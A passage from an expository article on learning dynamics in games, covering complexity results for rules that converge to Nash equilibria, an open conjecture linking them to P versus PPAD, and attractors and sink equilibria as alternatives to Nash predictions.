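| Also keep every equilibrium at rest, with the same score for connected equilibria | No |

A simple rule meets the first two. It chooses one equilibrium and moves every profile straight towards it, with the distance to that equilibrium as the score. Making the speed proportional to NashConv turns every other equilibrium into a rest point as well. In nondegenerate games, this modified rule satisfies even the strictest definition.

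A second family of rules orders all the equilibria along some direction and divides the set of profiles with a hyperplane through every second one. Play on a hyperplane moves toward the equilibrium on it, and play between hyperplanes moves toward the equilibrium between them, with a gradual blend near each hyperplane to keep the rule continuous. In the A/B coordination game, one can order the equilibria by $x + y$, so the only hyperplane is the line $x + y = 2/3$ through the mixed equilibrium. Play on one side of this line goes to A and play on the other to B, whereas the replicator equation divides the same square along a curve.

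These rules are flawed as models of learning because finding the direction of each step seems to require knowing the equilibria in advance. Biggar and colleagues call a rule locally tractable if computing one step takes polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the length of the game's description. PRD is locally tractable. With two players and 50 strategies each, a step takes about 5,000 multiplications to compute the payoffs, plus a little work for the projection.

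They then show that making the convergent rules tractable would have consequences that most computer scientists consider very unlikely. Their results refer to these classes of problem:

- **P** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- **NP** contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed proof of "yes" can be checked in polynomial time.
- **RP** contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve with no false "yes" answers and at least an even chance of detecting a true one.
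- **PPAD** contains the search problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium. A solution always exists, but nobody knows a fast general way to find one.
- **PLS** contains the search problems that reduce to local search, in which each quick step improves a score until no further improvement is possible.
- **CLS** contains the problems in both PPAD and PLS.

If the straight-line rule were tractable in every game, P would equal PPAD. One step gives a line that passes through an equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues show how to find any equilibrium on a given line in polynomial time. (Finding one in a flat region is still easy if its number of dimensions is fixed, but NP-hard if that number grows as a power of the size of the game.)

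If the rule with walls could be computed efficiently in every nondegenerate game, NP would equal RP. A game with a single equilibrium has no walls, so every step points straight at that equilibrium. In a game with several equilibria, blending changes the direction of almost every step so that it doesn't point straight at any of them. Checking whether the line along the step from one random profile reaches an equilibrium would therefore show whether the game has more than one, which is NP-hard to decide.

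The third result, which does not depend on a particular construction, is that PPAD would equal CLS if a convergent rule and its score were both tractable in every game. This is because following the rule would be a local search in which every step improves the score and only equilibria are end points. The theorem assumes that the rule reaches an exact equilibrium in finitely many steps, using numbers of limited length, so it does not directly cover rules like the replicator equation, which may approach an equilibrium without reaching it.

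### The open conjecture

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if some locally tractable rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, then P equals PPAD. They consider the conjecture plausible mainly because decades of searching have not produced such a rule.

The known difficulty of computing equilibria limits the speed of learning rules, but it does not imply the conjecture. A rule with easily computed steps might need exponentially many of them, so it need not be a fast algorithm. Finding an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game is as hard as any problem in PPAD if the tolerance shrinks as a certain power of the game's size. Unless P equals PPAD, no deterministic rule with easily computed steps can reach that accuracy in polynomially many steps in every game. This applies to PRD with any easily computed schedule for the floor.

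The natural way to prove the conjecture would be to treat the rule as a black box, ask for its steps at various profiles and work out an equilibrium from the answers. Biggar and colleagues show that this cannot work if P differs from PPAD. They imagine an adversary who answers every query with a tiny step of the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule,

$$[u_a - \bar u]_+ - x_a\sum_b [u_b - \bar u]_+,$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative numbers by zero. The rest points of this rule are exactly the Nash equilibria, but it can cycle. The questioner could have computed these answers alone, so they reveal nothing new. Afterwards, the adversary can fill in the rest of the rule so that it agrees with every answer and still converges, by sending all profiles outside tiny balls around the queried points directly to one equilibrium.

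A proof would therefore need a different method. PRD circles the equilibrium of Matching Pennies without converging, so it is not a counterexample. A better projection or a well-chosen schedule for the floor might make it converge in more games, but if the conjecture holds and P differs from PPAD, no deterministic, tractable rule for adjusting current strategies will converge in all games.

### Predicting attractors instead

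If play often fails to reach a Nash equilibrium, it might be useful to predict where it goes instead, as Jordan's game shows. Six of the game's eight pure strategy combinations form a cycle in which one player at a time wants to switch. Under the replicator equation, play follows this cycle, staying near each combination for a while before moving to the next. Before a player switches, the probability of its other strategy has been shrinking for two stays and must grow back during the third. Each stay is therefore about as long as the previous two together, and the lengths grow by a factor of about 1.6. The probability floor in PRD stops this growth but not the cycle. The three players together earn 2 at each combination in the cycle, compared with 1.5 at the Nash equilibrium. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* cites earlier work on a family of such games in which the advantage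 of the cycle can be arbitrarily large.

Papadimitriou and Piliouras suggested in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (2018) describing a game's outcome by its chain recurrent profiles. Every game has such profiles under any continuous learning rule, and play always approaches them. Milionis and colleagues object that slight changes to the rule can completely change the set of these profiles, which is a serious drawback when the rule is only a rough model of behavior.

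Attractors are a more robust choice. Biggar and colleagues propose defining the meaning of a game as how the replicator equation maps a distribution over starting points to a distribution over attractors. For the A/B game with uniformly random starts, the probabilities of A and B are the sizes of their basins. The list of Nash equilibria does not give these sizes, and it includes a mixed equilibrium that play almost never reaches.

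Finding the attractors is itself difficult. A promising shortcut uses α-Rank's graph of profitable switches to find sink equilibria. A sink equilibrium is a group of strategy combinations that can all reach one another along the graph's arrows, with no arrow leading out of the group. The simplest case is a strict pure equilibrium, which is a group of one. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025) explains that sink equilibria can be found in almost linear time in the size of the game, and that every attractor of the replicator equation contains at least one of them. A game therefore has finitely many attractors. Researchers have proved an exact match between sink equilibria and attractors only in special cases, such as sinks that form a single cycle. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that polynomial-time algorithms can both describe all the attractors and find the one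 reached from a given starting point.

α-Rank rests on the same idea. Its creators, in *α-Rank* (2019), treat the mismatch between learning and Nash equilibrium as a reason to look for a different solution concept.

An attractor can also be a vague prediction. In Matching Pennies, closed loops fill the whole set of strategy profiles, so that set is the replicator equation's only attractor. The Nash equilibrium is more informative because it gives the exact time average.

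The replicator equation's attractors do not always carry over to PRD either. For the single player with one very bad strategy, the replicator equation's only attractor is playing the best strategy with certainty. PRD has another attractor, the rest point where the best strategy is played with its minimum allowed probability.
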